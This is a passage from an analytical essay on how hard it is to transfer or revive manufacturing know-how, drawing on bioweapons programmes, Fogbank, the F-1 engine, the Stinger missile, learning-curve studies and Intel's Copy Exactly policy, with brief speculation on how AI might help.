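Later events partly support him. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes how American laboratories used supercomputers and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion to train a new generation of designers. The laboratories still lost some skills, and struggled to remake a material called Fogbank. Senior managers say confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement, but without full tests the laboratories cannot directly check whether the new designers' judgement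 is as good as their predecessors'.

### Secrecy and organization in biological programmes

Biological weapons programmes have no expense comparable to the nuclear material that dominated the cost of a bomb, so their failures of staffing and organization are easier to see. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing these weapons is slow and expensive and rarely gives sponsors the results they expect, however much they spend. According to a review by the Arms Control Association, she relied partly on interviews with former American and Soviet scientists.

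In her explanation, management matters as much as skill. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, summarise how management affected the two largest programmes. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, secrecy and political interference led staff to focus on following procedure and sometimes to fake results. The American programme was poorly coordinated, repeatedly reorganised and given low priority. The Soviet Union still produced biological weapons on an enormous scale, so bad organisation made its programme wasteful but did not stop it.

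Written procedures were hard to transfer even within one country. Laboratories usually share them by also sending a researcher who can demonstrate them. Users then adapt the procedures and rarely record the changes, so the written version is soon out of date. The Soviet programme therefore had to move experienced people between sites as well as documents. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a study of a former site in Kazakhstan, found that much of the site's capability lay in its staff's accumulated experience, not just in money, recipes and equipment. Kathleen Vogel has criticised threat assessments for counting equipment and information while neglecting this kind of experience.

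Transferring a single expert may not be enough either. Much of a group's knowledge lies in who does which task with which tools, according to research on business organizations that Eden and colleagues cite. A newcomer can bring a skill that the new group is not set up to use.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to develop biological weapons and failed. In her article *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded from past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success. Her later book also discusses Aum Shinrikyo. According to *Book review*, a blog post about the book, she argues that such programmes tend to fail because their organizations neither keep tacit knowledge nor share it effectively. Secrecy makes these problems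 worse, because a group in hiding cannot openly recruit specialists or ask outsiders why something went wrong. It also has a reason to keep its own members from talking freely to each other, although laboratories usually catch mistakes through such conversations.

It is hard to tell how much of this failure tacit knowledge explains. Poor managers can ruin a project whose staff know everything they need to, and former weapons scientists may overrate their own experience. Most of what is known about these programmes also emerged only after 1991. The cause matters for AI because software could reduce forgetting by preserving records when staff leave and passing them between teams, but it would help much less where frightened or ambitious people had falsified the records.

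Skills can also become easier over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first it worked only for a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Eden and colleagues ask whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions will hold for newer tools such as gene editing. Recent trials of AI help in biology also bear on this question. Studying past programmes cannot settle it, because their staff had neither these tools nor AI help.

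## Reviving technologies that had gone out of production

Making something again can be hard even when nothing as drastic as the uninvention of nuclear weapons has happened. Factories often close production lines, and sometimes a government wants the product back twenty years later. These restarts are a good test of what documents can pass on, because the original makers succeeded and had no reason to hide anything from their successors, who often work for the same company or agency. Rivalry and secrecy, which complicate the cases of the laser and the bomb, matter much less here.

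### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry on Trident missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, and in 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads, decided to make more to refurbish the W76. The work ran late, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into why.

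According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The original production buildings were gone, except for a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

NNSA knew about the problem from the start and planned three precautions. It would open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise at the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute with the contractor over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003, when the money went to other warheads. The agency dropped the substitute at the outset, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment,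 NNSA warned that such assumptions are often wrong.

In March 2007 the staff found problems with their final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and factories, but the work still fell behind schedule. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008. The overrun was $69 million, with $22 million spent on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

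Los Alamos explained the technical cause in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which quotes the article, says NNSA had lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of the material. The rebuilt process failed because the original had depended on an impurity that its makers did not know was important. Some laser builders had similarly kept a wire short without knowing why it helped. Better record-keeping in the 1980s would have helped with much else, but nobody would have thought to mark the impurity as essential.

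Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that people exaggerated the loss of know-how. Some officials had cited it as a reason to design new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. The group, which favours disarmament, took the Los Alamos article to show that production had only needed some emphasis. That goes too far, since production got that emphasis under Code Blue and still missed its date. But GAO's dates partly support the group. The factory and the warhead were each a year late, so relearning the process took roughly the two years NNSA had originally allowed, and the factory's late opening explains most of the extra year.

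### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The rocket's blueprints survive on microfilm at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, according to a 2000 NASA correction reported in Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017). NASA was responding to a popular story that it had lost or destroyed the plans and could not build the rocket again. A federal archive in Georgia also holds some 82 cubic metres of Saturn documents.

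The correction is itself a little too simple. *Thunder in a bottle*, an article in The Space Review, draws on visits to several of the archives and reports large gaps. No complete set of plans ever existed in one place. Each contractor kept its own detailed documents and had no duty to save them once its contract ended. The special tools for building the rocket, some big enough to hold a fuel tank ten metres across, were scrapped.

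The engine fared much better than the rest of the rocket. NASA thought it might want the F-1 again, and Rocketdyne, which built it, ran a programme to preserve what its staff knew. The company compiled twenty volumes of technical material and recorded interviews with the people who had designed and made the engine, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. Several complete engines also survived in storage and on display.

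In 1992 Rocketdyne studied what it would take to make the F-1A, a more powerful version of the F-1. It found 248 current employees with experience of the engine and 76 retired ones who could come back. The company estimated that restarting production would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, including $100 million for four test engines and a spare. That was less than a fifth of the $1.77 billion, also in 1991 dollars, spent over eight years to develop the original engine. The estimate seems to have left out the work of reactivating the F-1's test stands, and it came from a company that would have won the contract. A similar study of another Apollo-era engine, *Advanced transportation system studies, technical area 3. Alternate propulsion subsystem concepts*, also expressed confidence that production could resume at reasonable cost. NASA never ordered the F-1A, so nobody found out whether the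 files and tapes were good enough.

NASA returned to the F-1 when it needed ideas for a booster for its new Moon rocket, the Space Launch System. Engineers at Marshall, some born after the last Saturn V flew, began with the old drawings and data, according to one of them, Nick Case, in a NASA release carried by SpaceRef. They also had an engine to study, and they took apart its gas generator, a small burner that drives the engine's fuel pump. *Resurrecting the F-1* (Gradl and Black, 2012) presents the team's use of 3D scanning to capture the engine's shape.

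The team also borrowed a gas generator from an almost pristine engine at the Smithsonian, and Space.com's *Blast from the Past* (2013) describes a 20-second firing on 10 January 2013. NASA had meant this engine for Apollo 11 but grounded it after a fault in a test, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*. The engineers fired the generator 11 times and recorded data that nobody had collected in the 1960s, in a form better suited to computer models, as NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* explains.

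The young engineers may have measured this part better in some respects than its makers had. But they were firing a component that skilled workers had built more than forty years earlier, and making a new one to the same standard would have been a much harder test of the archive.

*Thunder in a bottle* also questions whether anyone should want an exact copy. Welding, materials and machine tools have improved since the 1960s, so a modern team would redraw the parts and make many of them differently. Some of the lost know-how was about methods that nobody would use today. A capable designer, human or machine, could avoid needing the lost know-how by designing something new, but the new design would have its own unknowns and need its own tests.

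### The Stinger missile

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile that entered service in 1981. Demand surged in 2022, when Ukraine used it against Russian aircraft. That May, the US Army ordered 1,700, but the Pentagon did not expect delivery until 2026.

Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023) reports that Raytheon brought back retired employees in their 70s to teach new ones how to build the missile. The company still had the blueprints, which dated from the Carter administration, and it took old test equipment out of storage. Wes Kremer, who ran Raytheon, said it would take about 30 months to start producing missiles, mainly because of the time needed to set up the factory and train the staff.

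Kremer said the missile had been out of production for 20 years, but production had not stopped completely. Janes (2022) reported that Raytheon was still making Stingers for a foreign customer, though it had very little material in stock. L3Harris (2024) says that the motor supplier's Arkansas plant had also kept working, making about 9,000 flight motors for foreign orders and for extending the life of American missiles. The US military, however, had bought no new Stingers for about 18 years. Raytheon therefore had to expand and modernise a small operation, yet it still wanted help from its retirees.

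Some of the delay arose because certain electronic components were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign the circuit cards and parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target. Perfect records and a fully trained workforce would not have prevented this. Raytheon also could not automate the old manual work without redesigning the whole seeker and putting the weapon through a long certification process, so workers would go on fitting the nose cone by hand, as they had four decades earlier.

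The first Stingers from the new production reached the Army only in 2026, according to InternetUA's *США заново вчаться виробляти ПЗРК Stinger, який раптом знову став потрібен* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Military Watch Magazine article. The source is weak, but the date matches the Pentagon's original forecast. In July Raytheon (2026) announced plans to double production with European partners, including the German company Diehl Defence, which will make the guidance section. Fiorenza, in *RTX's Raytheon and Diehl Defence sign MOU on Stinger missile co-production*, notes that Diehl's predecessors made similar parts from 1992 to 2002, so this will be a second restart after a gap of more than twenty years.

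### What survived in each case

| | Documents | Hardware | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Few production records | A pilot plant | Almost none | Success, a year late and $69 million over budget |
| F-1 engine | Twenty volumes and taped interviews, but gaps in the wider rocket records | Complete engines, but not the rocket's tooling | 324 with experience in 1992 | No new engines; successful tests of old parts |
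| Stinger | Original blueprints | Stored test equipment and a small active line | Retirees in their 70s | Reported deliveries from 2026 |

Of the three cases, Fogbank had the fewest surviving staff and records, and it is the only one in which the makers followed a process and got a bad product without knowing why. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of documents, hardware and people, especially when the products differ so much, but they suggest why old hardware is valuable. An engineer writing a manual will leave out whatever seems unimportant, while a surviving engine or sample contains the important features even if nobody noticed them. Later engineers can measure it with instruments the makers didn't have, provided they think to measure the right thing. A scan of an engine part records its shape but not the metal's heat treatment.

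Sometimes engineers can reuse old material instead of recovering the lost process for making it. While NNSA was struggling with Fogbank, it was refurbishing the B61 bomb, which contained a plastic that the agency no longer made. Tests suggested that the old plastic would not work under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one and failed. It then found that it could take enough of the original plastic from B61 bombs it was dismantling. The military also dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old plastic. That requirement dated from the 1960s and no longer matched how the Air Force would use the bomb. The engineers had the requirement in writing but didn't know that the reason for it no longer applied.

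If a product's original makers never knew that a feature mattered, their successors have to discover it through measurement and experiment. NNSA spent a few tens of millions of dollars doing this with Fogbank, in a programme estimated to cost around $3 billion in total. The cost was modest partly because staff could make a batch, test it and try again. It would be much higher for a product whose faults appear only after years of use.

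### Preparing for a restart

A wider comparison suggests that restarting production is usually much easier than starting it. Birkler (1993), in *Reconstituting a Production Capability*, studied 11 aircraft programmes that manufacturers had shut down and restarted, or seriously considered restarting. The time from contract to first delivery was one or two years shorter for the restart than for the original programme. The table gives the labour needed for the first restarted unit as a share of the labour needed for the first original unit.

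| Type of labour | Share of original |
|---|---|
| One-time preparation | About 10% |
| Production and quality checks | About 50% |
| Tooling | About 40% |
| Engineering | About 20% |

After that, labour per unit fell more slowly than it had the first time, perhaps just because there was less left to learn on the restarted lines.

Excluding one-time preparation, engineering labour fell furthest and production labour least, as one would expect if designs survive a shutdown better than shop-floor skill does. But production labour may have fallen least because making a first unit takes a lot of physical work, however well the staff remember the job. The sample also leaves out hopeless cases, which nobody seriously considers restarting, and some of its figures came from proposals rather than completed restarts. Birkler warns that a restart might be less practical if a whole industry had declined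 and its skilled workers had dispersed. The only evidence on restarts without the original company was anecdotal, and it suggested that they would still be possible, at an unknown cost.

Birkler advised preparing for a restart before the production line closes, by storing the important tools, filming the work and interviewing key staff. This could cost less than disposing of the tools under the usual government rules. Birkler wanted the Defense Department to pay, because manufacturers have little reason to store bulky equipment at their own expense for an order that might never come. The advice rests mainly on what contractors said would help. The programmes in the study had done very little of this preparation, but their restarts still saved a great deal of labour.

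Weapons laboratories now treat preserving knowledge as a job in itself. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to the subject, covering the laboratory's research centre for historical records and new ways of training staff. A language model could make such collections more useful by searching twenty volumes and hundreds of hours of tape for every mention of a troublesome part, finding where two engineers disagreed, and suggesting what to ask them next. This would help most with relational tacit knowledge, which Raytheon's retirees presumably had a lot of.

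Fogbank would have been harder because there were few records to search, and a retired worker had no reason to mention an impurity that had never seemed important. A model with a good knowledge of chemistry might still have listed impurities as a possible cause, which could have prevented some failed batches. The staff would then have had to make and test new batches. By 2007 NNSA also had another option, because better computer simulations let it assess a substitute material with more confidence than in 2000.

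The interviews also have to be done while the experienced people are alive. Rocketdyne could draw on 324 of them in 1992, about two decades after the last Saturn V flew, but *Thunder in a bottle* notes that far fewer remained fourteen years later. An AI system can study the tapes after these people die, but it can't ask them new questions.

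## Learning and forgetting in shipyards and aircraft plants

The aircraft makers in Birkler's study kept enough know-how through a shutdown to build the first restarted plane with about half the original production labour. Factories also gain and lose know-how while they are running. Many record the hours each ship or aircraft takes, so economists can estimate how fast a factory learns, and sometimes how fast it forgets, without asking anyone to explain what they know.

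### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a paper on how the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a factory makes more of them. Economists now call the pattern Wright's law, or the learning curve:

C(x) = a·x^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−b), known as the progress ratio. If the progress ratio is 80 per cent, b is about 0.322. If the first unit then takes 100 hours, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the thousandth about 11. Most of the improvement comes early, because the first doubling requires one more unit while the doubling from 500 to 1,000 requires 500 more.

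Wright applied the formula to the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, as *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* points out. So if the first plane took 100 hours and the average after two was 80, the second took only 60. Later economists have often applied the formula to each unit separately. According to Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, Wright's estimates led engineers to accept a 20 per cent fall with each doubling of cumulative output as typical. Defence analysts still routinely use learning curves to estimate what weapons will cost (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025).

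Thompson (2012) writes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. His caution was sensible, because costs could fall as workers got quicker with practice, but also as managers bought better tools and engineers redesigned awkward parts. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) noted that gains range from a few per cent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. They added that much of what looks like learning comes from initial spending on training, extra engineers and getting new equipment to run properly. The difference matters because a newcomer may be able to buy the equipment but would still need the practice.

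### The Liberty ships

The best-known test of the learning curve comes from the building of Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards produced in huge numbers during the Second World War. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labour needed to build one fell by 55 per cent. At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first ship took 1.73 million labour hours and the fastest, three years later, took 406,000, according to ATD (2005), an association for workplace trainers. That comparison exaggerates the typical gain because it compares the yard's first ship with its fastest.

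In 1965, the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall in hours to learning by workers and organizations, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer's *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). Peter Thompson later found records that earlier researchers hadn't used. His *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, in a 1997 draft, showed that output per worker at Calship rose as the yard acquired more equipment per worker. It also showed that ship quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures, fell. According to Lafond and colleagues, the 2001 published version found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the gain came from the extra capital.

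A yard that installs a bigger crane needs fewer hours per ship even if its workers have learned nothing, and any rival with enough money could buy the same crane. So Thompson's result makes the Liberty ships much weaker evidence that a newcomer must build hundreds of ships to become good at it. But someone still had to know which equipment to buy and how to organise the work around it. Lafond and colleagues also cite a 1945 study of wartime yards, which found that the speed of improvement varied more between yards than between ship types within a yard. This suggests good management mattered too.

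### Experience or the passage of time

Costs might also have fallen because methods were improving everywhere, including in factories that had built very little. Economists usually find it hard to separate this effect from that of experience. In a growing industry, total output increases over time, just as general knowledge of methods does. Lower prices also attract more orders, so falling costs can cause higher output as well as result from it.

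The war made the separation easier. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, mostly regardless of price, and their orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford's output of one armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours needed per car kept falling. Lafond and colleagues used this unevenness to fit a version of Wright's law with an added term for time:

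C = k·x^(−b)·e^(−gt)

Here k is a constant, x is cumulative output, t is the number of months elapsed, and g is the monthly rate at which costs fall regardless of how much the factory has made. They applied it to three sets of American wartime data. The last column of the table shows how much costs fall with each doubling of cumulative output, based on their estimates of b and with the effect of time removed.

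| Data | Share of the fall due to time | Fall per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 33% | 14% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 54% | 7% |

They conclude that experience and time each explain roughly half of the fall in costs. In the contract data, however, the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own trend over time, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Factories had also made some of the products before the war, and nobody knows exactly how many. Under plausible assumptions about this earlier output, time explains less than about 70 per cent of the fall.

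Neither half is a clean measure of know-how. The half that the formula assigns to time includes the effects of research and ideas from other industries, and the half it assigns to experience includes the effects of any investment that grew with output. A study of Boeing's wartime B-17 bomber plant that accounted for equipment found that productivity stopped rising when the plant cut production, so its author rejected total past output as the cause of the gains. Lafond and colleagues did not see that pattern across their own data. They think experience does lower costs, but say their data cannot show how.

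### Organizational forgetting

In Wright's formula a factory never loses what it has learned. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple tested this assumption on wartime shipyards. They replaced total past output with a stock of experience that shrinks a little every month:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is the stock of experience in month t, q(t−1) is the previous month's output and δ is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, nothing is lost and E(t) is just total past output, the measure Wright used. Argote and her colleagues found that the yards lost experience, and faster than an aircraft maker that Benkard later studied.

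Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records and allowed for changes in the mix of ships. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, and possibly none, so the shipyard evidence for forgetting is doubtful.

Forgetting is also hard to detect when production runs smoothly, as it usually does under military contracts. Benkard points out that the same data could fit a 20 per cent fall per doubling with no forgetting, or a 25 per cent fall with 5 per cent forgetting. He studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner whose production was very uneven. Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from four to 42 a year as the airline business went up and down.

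Labour per plane fell at first, as Wright's law would predict. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, peaking at the 181st plane in March 1980. A model without forgetting fits the first 112 planes well but fits Lockheed's whole production run badly. When Benkard added forgetting to the model, it explained most of the remaining variation.

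Benkard estimated δ at 0.96 a month, so only 61 per cent of the stock of experience survived a year. He considered other explanations for the rising hours, but a strike in late 1977 came when production was already low and had little effect on the schedule, and neither economies of scale nor the cost of changing the production rate fitted the data well. Some of the rise came from the introduction of a new, shorter version of the plane. He estimated that about 70 per cent of the experience with one version carried over to the other, so the first plane of the new version needed about 25 per cent more labour than another plane of the old version.

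Lockheed could lose experience without any worker forgetting how to do a job. When orders fell, it laid people off, and when they recovered it often could not rehire the same people. Its union contract also let senior workers move into better jobs that fell vacant and take junior workers' jobs during layoffs. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. The explanation is convincing, but Benkard inferred the forgetting from output and labour hours and had no staff records to test it with.

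### What a slow year costs

Suppose a plant has long been building two planes a month and forgets at the rate Benkard estimated. Its stock of experience settles at 50, because the 4 per cent it loses each month equals the two planes it adds. Output then falls to one plane every two months for a year. At the end of that year the stock is

50 × 0.96¹² + 0.5 × (1 − 0.96¹²)/0.04 ≈ 30.64 + 4.84 ≈ 35.5

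Benkard estimated b at 0.63 for experience measured in this way. Labour per plane therefore rises by a factor of (35.5/50)^(−0.63), or about 1.24, which is 24 per cent more than before the slowdown. A year after the plant goes back to two planes a month, each plane still needs about 13 per cent more labour. If the plant had stopped completely for the year instead of slowing down, the initial increase would have been about 36 per cent.

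Forgetting also limits how much a plant can improve while its production rate stays steady. In this example, a new plant building two planes a month would approach a stock of experience of 50 planes but never pass it, so its labour per plane would level off. To improve further, it would have to build faster, retain more of its experience or change its methods.

### A new shift at a car plant

The aircraft data show how many hours each plane took, but not where the know-how was. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) uses much more detailed records from a car plant whose owner had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organised the workers into teams. The plant's computers logged several hundred operations, and any defects, on each of nearly 200,000 cars made over a year.

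In mid-August, when production began in earnest, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. Each doubling of output cut defects by about 19 per cent, very close to Wright's figure for costs. Separate inspections of finished cars found a similar fall, so the workers had not simply stopped reporting problems. After allowing for output, the researchers found no further improvement over time. This differs from the wartime results, but the plant's equipment barely changed all year, which left little room for progress from outside.

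Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second one, whose workers had spent a week watching the first shift at work. The second shift's defect rate was slightly lower than the first's from the start and averaged 5 to 10 per cent lower over the year. If the know-how had been mostly the first-shift workers' own knowledge and skill, the second shift should have begun with around 70 defects per car.

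Even if the newcomers learned a lot in their week of watching, that would not explain why they did better than the people they had watched. Other records also suggest that much of the know-how was not in individual workers. The stations that caused the most defects on one shift tended to cause the most on the other, although different people worked there. Absences raised defects only slightly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because team members rotated through each other's tasks and could cover for a missing colleague.

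Levitt and colleagues think that most of the learning went into the plant's equipment and organization. Each team had a whiteboard where workers noted problems, and managers came by about every two weeks to fix those they could at reasonable cost. A worker who kept struggling with an awkward tool could get someone to adjust it, and everyone who used the tool afterwards would benefit without learning anything. In the version of the paper published a year later, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) concluded that workers were an important channel for this knowledge but did not retain most of it.

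So a plant's equipment and layout can hold know-how without anyone writing a manual. An adjusted tool or a rearranged workstation preserves the solution to a problem but not necessarily the reason for it. Someone who rebuilds the line elsewhere may leave out the adjustment, as the makers of the new Fogbank left out an impurity. This is one reason a chipmaker might copy a whole factory, including details that seem unimportant.

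The plant's know-how was also quite specific to each version of the car. The second version started with many more defects than the first had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. The third still had about twice as many defects as the others at the end of the year. While workers were getting used to the third version, defects in the first rose by almost 30 per cent, perhaps because people who had been fixing its problems were busy elsewhere.

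Production of the L-1011 may have depended more on individual workers. Benkard explains that labour-intensive industries such as aircraft and shipbuilding learn mainly through workers repeating their tasks, while industries that rely more on equipment learn mainly by adjusting the process. A car plant falls in between. An outsider who bought a closed car plant with its tools in place might therefore get much more of its know-how than one who bought an empty aircraft factory, but neither would get much of it from technical papers.

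### Learning curves and a faster thinker

Wright's law relates cost to the number of units a factory has built, and doesn't account for how much thought goes into building them. Taken literally, a plant with an 80 per cent progress ratio that takes 100 hours to build its first unit has to build about a thousand before it can make one in 11 hours. An AI system that thought a thousand times faster than the plant's engineers would not reach that rate any sooner unless it also sped up production.

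The literal reading is probably too strict. Levitt and colleagues suggest that output may only accompany the real cause of improvement, which is the knowledge a firm builds deliberately. When a product is new, it makes sense to run the line slowly and spend time solving problems. As problems become rarer, the firm speeds up the line. Costs or defects then fall as output rises, even if making more units is not what teaches the firm most.

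Two other studies that Lafond and colleagues cite support this view. The first, on the chemical industry, found that costs followed production experience most closely for products with their own research projects on how to make them. The second found substantial technical progress before products reached the market. Much of what looks like learning from production may therefore be research, and a faster thinker could speed up at least the work between experiments.

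Such a system might also learn more from each unit, which would make the curve steeper. If the progress ratio were 70 per cent instead of 80, the plant would reach 11 hours at about the 75th unit instead of the thousandth. None of these studies tested whether better analysis could improve a curve that much, but the car plant had obvious room for improvement. A fifth of its stations caused more than 80 per cent of the defects, its computers recorded which stations these were, and a problem could wait two weeks on a whiteboard before a manager saw it. Software could have read the logs and whiteboards every night and proposed changes the next morning.

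Workers would still have to try the changes on real cars. This would not take long at the car plant, where one shift could make more than 2,000 cars a week and a change that removed a common defect would show up in the records within hours. An L-1011 took 7 to 15 months to build, and Lockheed finished about 20 in an average year. Workers might not discover a mistake in an early part until final assembly, months later. Thinking faster would therefore help most with goods that a factory makes quickly and in large numbers, and much less with ships and airliners.

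A system with enough money could also gain experience sooner by paying for more output, although these early units would be the most expensive. It might forget less than Lockheed did, since software does not resign or move to another job when a colleague is promoted. But new designs would still set it back. The shorter L-1011 and the later versions of the car both brought back some start-up difficulties in factories that were still making the older versions.

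## Moving a chip process from one factory to another

A chip company usually works out a new manufacturing process at one factory and then moves it to others. It owns the recipes, employs the people who wrote them and wants the new factory to succeed. Yet Intel's new factories used to make more faulty chips than the original one for months after a move. Intel solved this by copying the whole factory, including details that nobody could show mattered.

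### Why a working process is hard to move

A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), a thesis based on work at Intel, describes the basic cycle, in which machines deposit a film, use light to transfer a pattern onto it, and etch away the unwanted parts. Other steps add impurities that change how the silicon conducts electricity. A modern process has many hundreds of steps, so small losses add up. If each of 700 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only about half the chips would survive.

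The steps also affect one another, so engineers cannot perfect each one separately. By the 1990s Intel had found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water could change the results, and the length of a cooling hose had once caused a disastrous failure. A wafer spends weeks in the factory, and some faults appear only when someone tests the finished chips. By then the factory has started many more wafers with the same fault.

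The main measure of success is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple formula relates it to the area of each chip, A, and the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, D:

Y = exp(−A·D)

With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61 per cent of 1 cm² chips will work. With 0.1, about 90 per cent will. The formula assumes that defects fall at random and that one is enough to ruin a chip. Real defects tend to cluster, so more chips work than the formula predicts.

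Larger chips are much harder to make. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield for a chip of 8 square centimetres would be only 45 per cent. According to *21st Century Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), from Intel's technical journal, yield rose from 40 per cent in 1975 to 85 per cent in 1997, while chips grew from 0.3 to 1.5 square centimetres. By the formula, defects per square centimetre must have fallen from about 3 to 0.11, a 28-fold improvement that the yields alone don't show.

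### Intel's transfers before Copy Exactly

Intel used to treat a move as a chance to improve the process. The new factory could choose its own equipment and methods as long as the finished product matched a list of electrical and physical measurements. Fong explains that yield typically fell after the move and then climbed back, a pattern staff called the "Intel U".

Intel moved one process, with features about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, to three factories. The first was new and roughly matched the development line. The other two, which already made different products, adapted the process to their existing equipment and habits. They needed several months of emergency work to catch up, and by then the first factory had moved further ahead. Each factory was in effect learning the same things separately. With the next process, a reliability problem delayed a new factory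 and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

A year was a long time because Intel replaced its processes every two to two and a half years. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) wrote that uncontrolled innovation by engineers limited output during the one-micron transfer. The engineers' training and employers had always encouraged them to innovate, but each change added another possible cause to investigate when something went wrong.

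### Copying everything that might matter

For its next process, which had half-micron features, Intel introduced a policy called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it. They could make an exception only if copying was physically impossible, as with the different mains voltage at the European factories, or if a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit.

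The rule covered the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. Intel reasoned that a vacuum line with fewer bends might reach the same pressure as the original under ideal conditions, but behave differently while the pressure was changing or as the equipment aged.

The engineers then checked the copy at four levels, in this order:

1. The inputs to each machine, such as gas flow, temperature and pressure.
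2. The result of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. Small test structures made by several steps together.
4. The finished chips.

At each level, the engineers used statistical tests to check whether the two factories differed by more than the normal variation in their measurements could explain. If so, the engineers had to find the cause before going on. They were not allowed to adjust another setting to compensate, because that could leave a second mismatch in something nobody was measuring.

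Intel reported that two new factories running the half-micron process matched the development line's yield, and that by 1998 its new factories routinely matched it from the first trial wafer. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, the engineers had only a short list of differences to check. Within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe. Intel thought the error would have taken many weeks to find under the old system.

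These results come from Intel's own staff. They also compare different generations of technology, so better equipment and more practice at moving processes between factories may explain some of the improvement. But the lag fell from about a year to almost none, a change large enough that copying probably helped a great deal.

Copy Exactly can transfer know-how that nobody has put into words, because an engineer can copy the bends in a pipe without knowing whether they matter. The first British laser builders kept a wire short because they had seen it done that way, and Intel deliberately applied the same approach to a whole factory.

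The rule works only for someone with access to the original factory. Intel's engineers inspected both factories, used the same documents and sat on joint committees, and Intel asked its suppliers to introduce any change at the development line first. An outsider with stolen recipes would have none of this. People can also copy only the details they are able to notice and reproduce, so they could still miss differences in how carefully two crews maintain a machine.

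### The cost of changing anything

A company that copies everything must also control every later improvement, or its factories will no longer match. At Intel, a proposed change needed a detailed report and approval from up to three committees, which reviewed more than 75 reports a week. Fong followed one small proposal through this system.

The proposal was about furnaces that heat wafers in batches. Each furnace had a rack where the next batch could wait, to save loading time. The factories had to decide whether to start that batch immediately or first measure the one that had just come out. Starting immediately was faster, but if the furnace had gone wrong, the factory could lose two batches instead of one. Engineers at the development factory preferred to start immediately, but other factories thought it too risky, and the committee chose to wait for the measurements.

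Then a reviewer asked whether wafers would collect dust in the rack. Intel had used these racks for two generations of technology, but none of the earlier reports Fong could find had data on this. In an experiment he describes, wafers in the rack collected more particles than wafers outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the proposal went ahead. Someone else worried that heat from the furnace might grow a layer of oxide on the waiting wafers. A test with 13 wafers in the rack and 12 outside found no growth.

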